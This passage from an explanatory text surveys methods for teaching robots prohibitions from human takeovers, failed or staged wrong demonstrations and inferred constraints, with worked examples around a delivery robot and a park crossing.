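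Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the random exploration and the simulated users with people. The task was to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors, told to explore the arena safely, spent 160 hours steering around it. They did not have to be good at collecting apples. Contractors then spent ten hours on imagined clips. For each clip, they drew a curve that rose as the nearest apple came closer and went below zero near the edge.

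The resulting learner ate two apples on average. A standard learner ate all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them the contractors' mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the curves with the three simple labels, the learner ate barely one apple. Only about ten of the 500 clips in the first round showed anyone eating an apple, so the labels conveyed very little about the goal. The curves did convey it, so these contractors supplied much more than prohibitions.

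The method still depends on people who can move around safely, which few can do in a helicopter. It also works best when danger approaches gradually. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there are almost no states between safe and broken for a person to label.

### Copying the correction or using only the stop

When a volunteer takes over the controls at the school gate and drives the robot back to the market street, the takeover shows that something was wrong, and the driving shows what the volunteer would do instead.

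DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, and its variants learn from the driving. In DAgger, an expert names the right action for each state the learner reaches. In HG-DAgger, a person takes over when they see fit, and the program trains on what they do. Both methods assume the person is close to optimal, so the robot would still learn the volunteers' slow route.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses ordinary reinforcement learning to look for behaviour that avoids human interventions. The step just before a person intervenes gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. In the paper's example, a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision. A learner that copied this driver would learn to brake hard, but RLIF can learn to stay out of the situation that made braking necessary.

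Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated interveners of different skill. The table shows the results for the weakest. A score of 100 matches a reference expert in the two locomotion tasks, and the pen task score is the number of successes out of 100.

| Task, with the intervener's own level | RLIF, well-timed stops | RLIF, random stops | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand (10) | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
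| Walking on two legs (20) | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg (15) | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

With well-timed stops, RLIF far outperformed the programs that stood in for the people it learned from. Each of these interveners combined a weak policy that took over the controls with a separate judge that determined when it did so. The judge compared the weak policy's action with the learner's and usually triggered a takeover if the weak policy's was clearly better. In the walking task, RLIF scored 103 with a judge trained at expert level, 67 with a middling judge and 34 with a poor one. RLIF can therefore make up for a weak policy, but with a poor judge it did worse than simply copying the ten expert trajectories that all the learners started with, which scored 44.

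The same dependence appears in their theory. Call the *shortfall* of a policy the amount by which its reward falls below the best possible. Under their assumptions,

learner's shortfall ≤ min(judge's shortfall, intervener's shortfall) + δε / (1 − γ).

The judge's shortfall is the shortfall of a policy that acts on the judge's estimates. δ is how much worse an action must be before the person steps in, and ε is how often the learner's actions differ from those of the judge or the intervener. γ is below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only the intervener's shortfall. Both are upper limits, so the comparison is between worst cases.

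RLIF also worked on a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, about twenty minutes in all, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 trials, and after seven rounds it unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of trials. The operator was an expert user, so these trials do not test weak demonstrators.

In the simulations, the intervener usually steps in when it has a clearly better action, so each stop reflects the learner's skill as well as the limits it must respect. If the volunteers stop the delivery robot only for forbidden acts, the best policy under RLIF's rewards is to stay in the depot, where nobody will stop it. The Atari learners avoided this problem because their goal came from the game score.

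### When people really take over

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded when eight participants intervened while supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. Participants usually took over after the robot's progress had stalled or gone backwards over the preceding steps, rather than in response to a single bad action. The robot's actions at the moment of takeover were about as good as at other times, so RLIF's penalty would often fall on an action that was no worse than the rest. When four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed.

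The participants' corrections were suboptimal too, so Teegavarapu and colleagues use them as hints about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, mainly rewards success at the task and adds a small bonus for actions the person took during an intervention. It keeps two estimates of future reward so that it does not credit the bonus to the mistakes that led to the takeover. On a real robot arm, success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than with the comparison methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. In the hardest test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL succeeded in half of 30 attempts, while the best comparison method never succeeded.

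The finding about timing complicates teaching prohibitions. A volunteer may take over because the robot is about to enter the schoolyard or because it has been stuck at a kerb for a minute, and the two look the same in the log. A blocker trained on both would learn to treat kerbs as forbidden. Separate buttons for "stuck" and "forbidden" would avoid this.

Drivers on real roads also often take over late, or when nothing is wrong. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeovers from cars in three Chinese cities. They treat the six seconds of driving before each takeover, and whatever followed from it, as suspect. For those seconds they generate alternatives by making the driver's correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the car's own plans. A scoring network, trained on normal driving and on the takeovers, ranks the alternatives. The best one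 replaces the recorded driving as a training example only if it scores clearly higher, which happened about a third of the time.

They then tested the driving models on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original model got through 70.9 per cent without a collision or other failure. Copying the recorded driving, corrections included, raised this to 75.3 per cent, and the new method raised it to 81.6 per cent. Copying made the model slightly worse when other cars cut in and when it had to pass an obstacle with oncoming traffic. The people in this experiment were ordinary drivers and safety testers whose main weakness was timing, so it provides less evidence about people who drive badly. The other vehicles in the reconstructions also followed their recorded paths and did not react to the model's driving.

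Other recent work automates the interventions, as Saunders and colleagues did with the blocker. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a program to detect when a robot's exploration is not making progress and to steer the robot back to a promising state. The program reduced human interventions by 57 per cent compared with the best earlier methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6 per cent. It deals with robots that are stuck, which is a problem of skill. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), still lets a person override the robot at any time as a separate safety layer.

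## Failed attempts and staged wrong examples

Volunteers who steer the delivery robot produce many recordings that the robot should not copy. Researchers call these *negative demonstrations*, a term that covers three different things.

In a *failed attempt*, the person tries to do the task and fails. For example, a volunteer sets out for the library along the market street, misjudges a kerb and tips the robot over. In a *rule-breaking success*, the person reaches the goal by doing something forbidden. A courier from another town, who does not know the rule, gets the robot to the library in eight minutes by crossing the schoolyard. In a *staged wrong example*, the person deliberately shows what the robot must not do. A volunteer drives the robot through the school gate on a Sunday, when the yard is empty, and marks the recording as wrong.

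The failed attempt shows no prohibition, because the volunteer obeyed every rule on the way to the kerb and would be glad for the robot to do almost the same thing without falling over. The courier's run shows one only if someone labels it, because otherwise it looks like an excellent delivery. The staged example also shows a prohibition, and it takes hardly any skill to produce.

A learner that treats all three alike will draw wrong lessons from some of them. If it steers away from everything in the recordings, it will learn from the failed attempt to avoid the market street. If it looks for improvements close to what people did, it will use the courier's run to find even faster ways across the schoolyard.

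### Searching around a failure

*Donut as I do* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) starts with a person who cannot do the task at all. In one task, a foam block lay at the edge of a table with one side sticking out, and a robot arm had to hit it from below so that it flipped up and stood on end. With too much momentum the block toppled over, and with too little it fell back. A person guided the arm through two attempts, and both failed.

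Averaging the two speeds would work only if the person's errors were evenly spread around the right speed. Grollman and Billard's *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011) makes two weaker assumptions, that the person is trying to do the task and that they try to correct earlier failures. Parts of the movement that are similar across attempts are then probably right. Where the attempts differ, the person was probably searching, so the robot should search there too.

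The method fits bell curves to the recorded speeds at each position of the arm, then replaces each bell curve with a "donut", which has a dip in the middle. In its most exploratory form, the donut is

D(v) = 2N(v; m, 2w) − N(v; m, w),

where N(v; m, w) is a bell curve over speeds v with centre m and standard deviation w. The two terms cancel at m, so D is zero there, and it peaks about 1.9w to either side. The robot moves at a speed where D has a peak. The more the attempts differ, the further from m it searches. Where they agree, the dip disappears and the robot roughly copies them. After each failed trial, the robot adds the trial to its data and fits the curves again.

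A longer paper, *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), reports that the robot stood the block on end after an average of 4.2 trials, over ten pairs of failed attempts. In a second task, it learned to launch a ball into a basket after 6.7 trials. It received no score for its trials and kept going until it succeeded. When Grollman and Billard added a score, their method needed about as many trials as a standard learning method on the block task (4.3 against 4.6), but its results varied much less. People needed 5.2 attempts at the block and 3.5 at the basket.

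These tasks had one moving joint. The method did worse on problems with more dimensions, such as simulated minigolf, where a player chooses the ball's position, speed and angle. Grollman and Billard collected failed attempts from six people and compared several ways of searching. Some put a dip at every failure, but the best method overall used no dips and searched near the person's last attempt. On one hard problem, it took 335 trials with one person's data, against 6,547 for a method with dips. With another person's data, it took 198 trials, against 59 with dips. Grollman and Billard concluded that people improve as they go and give a good indication of where to find success.

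So these failed attempts were useful mainly because they pointed towards the goal. *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, a follow-up on table tennis by Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, fits this reading. A robot learned faster from failed human attempts than from a random strategy, especially in higher dimensions.

Staged wrong examples break both assumptions, because the person is neither trying to succeed nor correcting anything. If a volunteer drives the robot through the school gate three times along the same line, the recordings will be very similar. The donut method would treat that similarity as evidence that the movement was right, and would copy the movement.

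### What successes and failures have in common

Inverse reinforcement learning can use failures too, if it also has successes to compare them with. In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson proposed a method for this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*. Osa and colleagues set out its objective in terms of *features*, which are measurable properties of a run. The learner looks for a policy π whose average features match those of the successes, and among such policies it maximises

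H(π) + Σ w(k) z(k) − (λ/2) Σ w(k)².

H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. For each feature k, z(k) is its average under the policy minus its average in the failures, and w(k) is a weight that the method also finds. λ keeps the weights small.

For any z, the best weight is w(k) = z(k)/λ. Substituting this turns the last two terms into Σ z(k)²/(2λ), so the learner gains by moving each feature away from its value in the failures, in either direction. The policy can still vary after matching the successes, because the failures may have started from other situations. The method begins with a large λ, which gives priority to matching the successes, and then reduces λ so that the failures count for more.

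Take three features: whether the robot reaches the goal, whether it stays in its lane, and whether it spills its load. In every success it arrives, stays in lane and spills nothing. In every failure it stays in lane but spills the load and never arrives. With λ = 1, the failures contribute these weights:

| Feature | Successes | Failures | Weight, with successes to match | Weight, failures alone |
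|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Stays in lane | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Spills the load | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first case, the learner already stays in lane because the successes did. The failures also stayed in lane, so z is 0 for this feature and doesn't affect lane-keeping. In the second case, the learner has nothing to match, and the policy furthest from the failures arrives, spills nothing and leaves its lane. Its squared distance from the failures is 3, compared with 2 for a policy that behaves like the successes.

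People who know the limits of a task but cannot do it usually obey the rules even when they fail. A learner trained only to differ from their failed attempts will therefore also learn to depart from every rule they obeyed. Successful demonstrations prevent this, but these people may have none to offer.

The comparison also doesn't show why two runs differ. Reaching the goal and spilling the load get weights of equal size, although failing to arrive shows a lack of skill and spilling may be forbidden. Even so, *Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method learns the task faster and generalises better than the version trained without failures.

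### Subtracting the wrong examples

Kalinowska and colleagues use a simpler method that works with both failed attempts and staged wrong examples. They describe a task by the share of time that a good performance spends in each state. To estimate these target shares, they add positive demonstrations and subtract negative ones. A controller then chooses movements that minimise the gap between the robot's own shares and the target shares, plus a penalty for effort. The method needs a model of how the robot moves, but no unlabelled data. If all the demonstrations are negative, it subtracts them from an even spread over all states.

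That last case can go wrong in the same way as the three-feature example. Suppose the delivery robot's world consists of the market street, the schoolyard and the library door, and we start with a third of the time in each. Subtracting, at half weight, a failed attempt spent entirely on the market street lowers the market street from 33 to −17 per cent and leaves the other two at 33. The robot then has a reason to spend as much time in the schoolyard as at the library door.

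The main experiment used recordings of 24 novices who tried to swing up and balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. For each person, Kalinowska and colleagues took three of the best attempts as positive demonstrations and three unsuccessful ones as negative. A controller that learned from all six kept the pole upright significantly longer than the person had, and longer than a controller that learned from the positive ones alone. In one case, a controller that learned only from three negative demonstrations raised the pole, though this took about 20 seconds. This probably worked because the pole has few other possible positions once hanging down is ruled out. Kalinowska and colleagues doubt that negative demonstrations alone would be enough for most tasks.

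They also simulated a robot arm that had to wipe a table without hitting an object on it, so here the negative demonstrations concerned a real limit. After learning from five positive demonstrations, the arm sometimes hit the object. After two negative demonstrations alone, it rarely hit the object but left much of the table unwiped. With three positive and two negative demonstrations, it never failed, and its median success rate was 100 per cent. This improvement came from the mixture and not from extra data, since the total was again five.

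### Moving away from people who break the rules

Ordinary records often include runs that succeed by breaking a rule, such as those of drivers who jump a red light and arrive early. In *UNIQ*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) developed a method for learning from such runs when nobody has labelled any good ones. It maximises the statistical distance between how often the learner takes each action in each state and how often the same happens in the undesired runs.

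UNIQ needs a small set of undesired runs and a much larger unlabelled set of good and bad runs. It first estimates how much more common each action is in the undesired runs than in the unlabelled ones. It then learns a reward that is low for actions typical of the undesired runs and high for other actions. Finally, it copies actions from the unlabelled runs, giving more weight to those that lead to high reward, so it can only learn skills that appear somewhere in the unlabelled data.

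Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. They counted a run as undesired if its total safety cost exceeded a threshold. The undesired runs came from a program trained to maximise reward with no limit on safety cost, so most of them did very well at the task. In the tests below, the unlabelled set held 400 safe runs and 1,600 undesired ones.

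| Task | Method | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | Copying all unlabelled runs | 27.1 | 48.8 |
| Reaching goals | UNIQ | 23.4 | 27.1 |
| Pressing buttons | Copying all unlabelled runs | 29.2 | 118.7 |
| Pressing buttons | UNIQ | 10.3 | 19.1 |

UNIQ had the lowest cost of the six methods in all twelve versions of these tasks. In two further tests, it also had a lower cost than a program that copied only safe runs. But it lost almost two thirds of the reward in the button task because, according to Hoang and colleagues, avoiding the undesired actions left it no high-reward options. It lost much less in the goal task, where safe and undesired runs earned similar rewards.

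One would expect this loss from maximising distance. The courier who crossed the schoolyard also stopped for pedestrians and put the parcel down gently. A robot trained to be as unlike the courier as possible may give up these habits too. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an undesirable run may contain good actions, and leave extracting them to future work.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, turn the same kind of evidence into a cost with a ceiling. They start with a few runs that earn a high reward but badly violate the constraints, and many unlabelled runs that also earn a high reward but vary in safety. A network assigns a cost to each action in each state, which adds up to a total C for each run. Training pairs a labelled run N with an unlabelled run U and raises

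P(N costs more than U) = exp(C(N)) / (exp(C(N)) + exp(C(U))).

An action that is equally common in both runs adds about the same amount to both penalty totals, so training does little to raise its penalty. Crossing the schoolyard therefore ends up with a high penalty, while the penalty for stopping for pedestrians stays low. Some unlabelled runs are worse than the labelled ones, but the comparison is right often enough to be useful.

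OSIL then copies the unlabelled runs as closely as it can while keeping the predicted cost below a ceiling. Burnwal and colleagues report that, on average across simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks, it learned safe behaviour nearly 2.8 times as well as the best earlier method, while keeping the reward high. Copying works here because the unlabelled runs are skilful. If they came from the volunteers, OSIL would learn to keep out of the schoolyard and take the market street.

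### Adding a good example

Another way to avoid throwing out good habits is to give the learner an expert to copy. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025), the method, called ContraDICE, minimises

KL(d‖g) − α KL(d‖b).

Here d, g and b are the frequencies of each action in each state for the learner, the good runs and the bad runs. KL(d‖g) is the sum of d log(d/g), which grows as d moves away from g. The learner moves towards the good runs and away from the bad ones, and α sets the strength of the push.

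A push of this kind can make training unstable, but it is harmless here as long as α is at most 1. Written out, the objective is

(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d log g + α Σ d log b.

The first sum is convex in d and the other two are linear. If α is at most 1, the objective is therefore convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. At α = 1 the first sum vanishes, and the learner maximises a reward of log(g/b) for each action. An action four times as common in good runs as in bad ones has a reward of about 1.4. An action equally common in both, such as lane-keeping, has a reward of zero, so the learner is again not pushed away from it.

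ContraDICE also needs unlabelled data. In the tests it received one expert run, ten bad runs and a large unlabelled set that included 30 more expert runs. It averaged 94.1 over 18 combinations of task and data, on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert. The tasks included simulated walking and controlling a robotic hand. Without the bad runs, the same method averaged 78.8. The largest gain, from 34.5 to 92.1, came in a task where the hand had to move a ball.

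However, the bad runs in these tests were mostly clumsy. In the walking tasks, for example, they came from programs that acted at random or had moderate skill, and the score measured only how well the learner did the task. These results show that failed attempts can help a learner improve its skill when it also has an expert example. They provide little evidence about learning prohibitions, even though the paper motivates the method with traffic violations and unsafe medical treatment.

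### Finding the step that went wrong

The volunteer who tipped the robot over drove badly for only two seconds, after ten minutes of driving well. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating every step of a failed run as equally undesirable. Its own method searches for the points where a failed run departs from a good strategy and trains the learner to avoid only those.

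Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, divide failed runs into parts to imitate, parts to avoid and unclear parts to discard. They train a scorer on successful demonstrations to predict how far the task has progressed after each action. They also train it on altered copies of these demonstrations, in which progress drops to zero after the robot's gripper opens or closes at the wrong moment. The scorer then rates each stretch of 16 actions in a failed run by how much predicted progress changes from start to end. Stretches with a clear gain are parts to imitate, and those with little or no gain are parts to avoid.

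Avoiding a stretch means making the policy worse at predicting the actions in it. There is no limit to how much worse it can get, so an unrestricted push can dominate training. CARF therefore adds the penalty

max(0, c − L),

where L is the policy's prediction error on the bad stretches and c is its current error on the good stretches of failed runs. If c is 0.20 and L is 0.05, the penalty is 0.15 and the policy moves away from the bad actions. Once L reaches 0.20, the push stops.

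Zhao and colleagues tested CARF on three simulated tasks and two real ones, hanging a mug on a stand and completing a short cooking sequence. The failures in the real tasks were genuine mistakes by people operating the robot remotely. CARF outperformed both a policy trained only on successes and one trained on all the data without distinguishing successes from failures.

Larger collections of failures are becoming available too. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) contains 124,354 runs from 85 tasks, sorted into 36 types of failure, and 29,500 of the runs have labels for individual events. The failures are by robots, so the dataset provides little evidence about how people fail. In simulation, using failure information to choose which demonstrations to train on gave results 16.7 per cent better than choosing at random. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) addresses the related problem of selecting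 which failed demonstrations are worth learning from.

Scoring steps by progress towards the goal is a sensible way to find clumsy ones, but it can miss forbidden ones. Suppose the courier drives the robot across a schoolyard, which is forbidden, and then gets it stuck on the library steps. A scorer that measures only progress will mark the schoolyard crossing as behaviour to imitate and the failure on the steps as behaviour to avoid. To prevent this, someone who knows the rule has to mark the crossing separately from the failure.

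## Inferring a prohibition from what people avoid

Constraint inference can identify the schoolyard as forbidden from how the volunteers drive, without anyone marking it. Nothing physically blocks the short cut through the schoolyard, yet no volunteer has ever taken it. The method treats this as evidence of a rule, on the reasoning that if people could have done better by some act and never did it, the act was probably forbidden.

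The learner here uses ordinary successful runs as evidence, so nobody has to press a stop button or deliberately demonstrate a wrong example. But it needs a way to measure which behavior is better, and it has to assume that people would normally choose the better behavior.

### Cheaper routes that nobody takes

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method based on this inference. Its inputs are the cost of any trajectory, a model of how the robot moves, and the start and end points of each task. The method assumes that each demonstration is the lowest-cost trajectory that obeys all the limits. Any lower-cost trajectory between the same two points must then break an unknown limit, so a sampling program generates as many of these trajectories as it can.

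If a trajectory scores better on the task than the one a person demonstrated, something along it must be forbidden, but we can't tell what. Suppose the map has G cells, each either safe or forbidden, which makes 2ᴳ possible maps. A demonstration proves that every cell it passes through is safe. A better-scoring trajectory through n other cells rules out only the maps in which all n are safe, or one map in 2ⁿ. For ten cells that is about one in a thousand, and for a single cell it is half. Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of a demonstration fixed and vary a short stretch of it, so that only a few cells could be the forbidden ones. A cell counts as definitely forbidden if it is forbidden in every map consistent with the evidence.

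In a small test on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, about 34 million maps of the forbidden cells were possible at the start. Four demonstrations cut these to 256, and the shortcuts that the demonstrators didn't take cut them to three. No further demonstration could have separated the last three, because two cells remained in doubt and no shortcut ran through only one of them.

Chou and colleagues also prove that the learner can be certain only about forbidden states within one time step of the forbidden region's edge. A trajectory that goes deeper passes through several forbidden states, and any of them could explain why people avoid that trajectory. The delivery robot could learn that the strip just inside the school gate is out of bounds, but not whether the middle of the yard is. Even parts of the edge can stay unknown, because cutting into a long straight edge and back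 out saves no distance.

The method can allow for imperfect demonstrators if someone knows how imperfect they are. Suppose a demonstration takes time t, which is at most a fraction δ longer than the fastest permitted route. Then only routes that take less than t/(1 + δ) are certain to be forbidden. The volunteers take 15 minutes, while the fastest permitted route, the canal path, takes 12. So δ is 0.25, and the learner forbids only the route through the schoolyard, which takes less than 12 minutes. With δ at 0, it would forbid the canal path too. But someone has to know about the canal path already to set δ at 0.25.

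Chou and colleagues tried a softer version on demonstrations from people steering a simulated car around an obstacle. They treated trajectories with a cost below 90 per cent of the demonstration's as certainly forbidden. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the assumed probability that a trajectory was forbidden fell steadily from one to zero. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments, as they had expected.

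### Choosing the most likely prohibition

Several maps often fit the evidence equally well, and Chou and colleagues gave no general way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how probable each would make the demonstrations. They start from the noisy-rationality model and let C be a candidate set of forbidden states and actions. A trajectory τ that avoids C then has the probability

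P(τ | C) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z(C),

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′ that avoid C. A trajectory that enters C has probability zero. If N people act independently and none of them enters C, the probability of all their demonstrations D together is

P(D | C) = Π exp(β R(τ)) / Z(C)ᴺ.

The top of this fraction does not depend on C, because the rewards are known and the demonstrations have already happened. Making the demonstrations as probable as possible therefore means making Z(C) as small as possible. Every trajectory that C rules out removes its own term from the sum, so

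Z(C) = Z(∅) × (1 − q),

where Z(∅) is the sum with nothing forbidden and q is the total probability that the model gave to the trajectories C rules out. This leads to Scobee and Sastry's rule: *choose the constraint that removes the most probability from expected behaviour while removing no demonstration.* Each demonstration's log probability then rises by −log(1 − q).

Taken literally, the rule has a useless solution, which is to forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only candidates that forbid a single state, action or feature. They add the candidate with the largest q, recalculate the probabilities, and repeat. This search may miss the best combination, but they prove that the set it finds always removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of the same size.

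They also need a rule for when to stop adding prohibitions. After each addition, they measure the mismatch between the demonstrations and the model's predictions as a KL divergence, which ContraDICE also uses to compare good and bad runs. If the next prohibition would reduce the mismatch by no more than a threshold, set at 0.1 in their main experiments, they leave it out and stop. A threshold on P(D | C) would not work well because that probability shrinks with every extra demonstration, even when the model fits equally well.

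### Three ways across a park

Suppose there are three ways to cross a park. Crossing the lawn has a reward of −2, taking the path −4, and taking a detour around the pond −6. The learner assumes β = 1 and observes ten people, who all take the path. The true rule is to keep off the grass, and the detour is allowed. The table shows the model's predictions under each set of prohibitions.

| Forbidden | Lawn | Path | Detour | Probability that all ten take the path |
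|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1 in 2 billion |
| Lawn | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.28 |
| Lawn and detour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The search first tries forbidding the lawn, which removes 0.867 of the probability, while forbidding the detour would remove only 0.016. The search cannot forbid the path, because people used it. Forbidding the lawn raises the probability of the path from 0.117 to 0.881. Since everyone took the path, the mismatch is −log P(path), so it falls by log(0.881/0.117), or 2.02, which is twenty times the threshold.

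The search next tests a prohibition on the detour. Forbidding the detour raises the probability of the path from 0.881 to 1, a log gain of 0.127. This gain is more than 0.1, so the learner adds a second prohibition. This one is false, because the people avoided the detour for being slow.

The last column of the table shows that the evidence for the second prohibition is weak. If only the lawn were forbidden, there would still be a 28 per cent chance that all ten people chose the path, so a second prohibition is hardly needed to explain their choices. The stopping rule doesn't account for this because it is based on the gain per demonstration. It would also add the false prohibition after a single person's demonstration.

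Watching more people also helps, because eventually someone takes the detour and the learner can no longer treat it as forbidden. If the model of how people behave is accurate, the chance that nobody takes the detour falls from 28 per cent with ten people to 0.2 per cent with fifty.

Assuming that people are less skilled, which means using a lower β, is a sensible precaution when inferring rewards, but it makes this problem worse. At β = 0.5, the gain from forbidding the lawn, the true prohibition, falls to 1.09, while the gain from forbidding the detour, the false one, rises to 0.31. The model now predicts that people will wander round the pond quite often, so it is more surprising that none of them did.

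Chou and colleagues' method would never forbid the detour in this example, because it treats only routes more efficient than the path as possibly forbidden. A false prohibition on the detour does no harm at first, since the robot would take the path anyway. But when the path closes for repairs, the robot will have no permitted way across the park.

### A grid and sixteen walkers

Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, where simulated walkers had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by a short route. The rules forbade certain cells, certain moves and a type of ground. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm picked out constraints of all three sorts, all of them correct.

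They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations. The share of false prohibitions rose as they lowered the threshold and fell as they added demonstrations, as expected from the park example. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the observed behaviour closely, but many of its prohibitions were false. A threshold of 0.1 gave few false prohibitions once there were enough demonstrations.

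The algorithm also missed some real prohibitions. The walkers could not move diagonally up and to the left, but someone heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever want to. Constraint inference can find a prohibition only if people would otherwise have a reason to do what it forbids. If driving through the fountain would never help the volunteers get where they are going, their records will never show that the robot must not do it.

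Scobee and Sastry divided a floor into cells one foot square and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but these made the others unlikely to be visited. It also wrongly marked three free cells. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more free cells.

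The reward in this test came from recordings of people crossing the same floor before the obstacle was there. This is a useful precaution with imperfect demonstrators, because the model already accounts for their habits and has to explain only the change in their behaviour. If the town recorded the volunteers during the school holidays, when they may cross the yard, the recordings would show that they ignore the canal path even then. The learner could use these recordings to infer the limits and still plan its own routes by travel time.

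### What the inference takes for granted

The calculation depends on the learner knowing the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so most methods fix the reward to keep the problem manageable. The ten people in the park may have kept off the lawn because they dislike wet shoes. If that dislike amounted to a penalty of 3 for crossing the lawn, the path would be the best route even without a ban.

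The survey uses a similar example to show why the difference between a ban and a penalty matters in a new place. Suppose that in another park the lawn has a reward of −2 and the path −6. A robot that learned a ban stays off the grass, but one that learned a penalty of 3 crosses it, because the resulting −5 is still better than −6.

For many jobs, it is reasonable to assume a known reward. The town, for example, can measure delivery times without asking the volunteers.

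The rule also requires that nobody in the data broke the prohibition. If an eleventh person cuts across the lawn, the learner can no longer forbid it, whatever the other ten did. The only candidate left is the detour, with a gain of about 0.02, so the search stops without finding any prohibition. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this weakness and suggest softening the requirement in future work. Until then, someone who already knows the prohibition has to remove the people who broke it from the data.

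Finally, the demonstrators have to be close to optimal, apart from random errors, and the volunteers are not. With β at 1 and the schoolyard already forbidden, banning the canal path brings a log gain of 3.0, thirty times the threshold. The model does not account for people avoiding a route because they have overlooked it or cannot manage it.

### Neural networks in place of lists

Scobee and Sastry's search checks candidate prohibitions one by one, which is impossible when a robot's position and speed can take any value. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of prohibitions with a neural network. They illustrate the problem with two bridges that lead to a goal. The lower bridge is the shorter route, but in the real world a lion is on it. The simulator where the learner trains has no lion, so the only sign of danger is that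 the expert takes the longer route.

Their network gives each action a in state s a score ζ(s, a) between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed. The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps, so a single forbidden step brings the whole trajectory close to zero. Training alternates between two stages:

1. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high reward that almost never takes steps with a low score.
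2. The network raises the scores of steps in the demonstrations and lowers the scores of steps that the new policy takes.

In the simplest case, the learner first takes the lower bridge. The expert never does, so the scores there fall. The next policy takes the upper bridge, as the expert does. The two adjustments in stage 2 now cancel out, and training stabilises. An extra term penalises low scores, so the network learns only as much prohibition as is needed to explain the demonstrations.

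The extra term matters because a noisy policy never stops exploring. In the park, a learner that keeps off the lawn still takes the detour about one time in eight, though nobody in the demonstrations does. Stage 2 will therefore also lower the detour's score, unless the penalty on prohibitions is strong enough to prevent this.

Anwar and colleagues report that, as with the Pong blocker, the learned constraints worked for new learners, including some with different bodies or rewards.

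Later methods address some of this scheme's weaknesses. The policy and the demonstrators visit many of the same places, where stage 2 pushes the scores in opposite directions and may wrongly mark safe states as forbidden. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a 2024 method by Peng and Billard first picks out the steps that are most reliably forbidden and trains the classifier on those. Another 2024 method, by Subramanian and colleagues, lets the user choose a confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. It can also indicate when there are enough demonstrations. Ten people on a path would presumably be too few to show that the detour is allowed.

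Demonstrations of several tasks can also help. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a version in which a single constraint must explain how experts behave under several rewards. Someone visiting the boathouse across the pond will take the detour, which shows that the detour is allowed, while people stay off the lawn whatever their errand.

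### How well the networks do

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on five simulated robots and on motorway driving. Each robot had to stay on one side of an invisible line, although it could get more reward by crossing. The driving tasks used traffic recorded on German motorways and set either a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a minimum distance of 20 metres from other cars.

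The maximum-likelihood method in the table is the neural version of Scobee and Sastry's rule. The second method estimates a range of possible constraints, samples from it, and makes the learner satisfy every sampled constraint. The third subtracts a penalty from the reward when a step looks forbidden, and the last is a plain classifier that separates the experts' steps from the learner's. Each figure is the percentage of test runs that broke the limit.

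| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer | Driving: speed | Driving: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 40 | 0 | 73 | 19 | 88 | 31 | 41 |
| Range of constraints | 0 | 2 | 39 | 7 | 59 | 24 | 31 |
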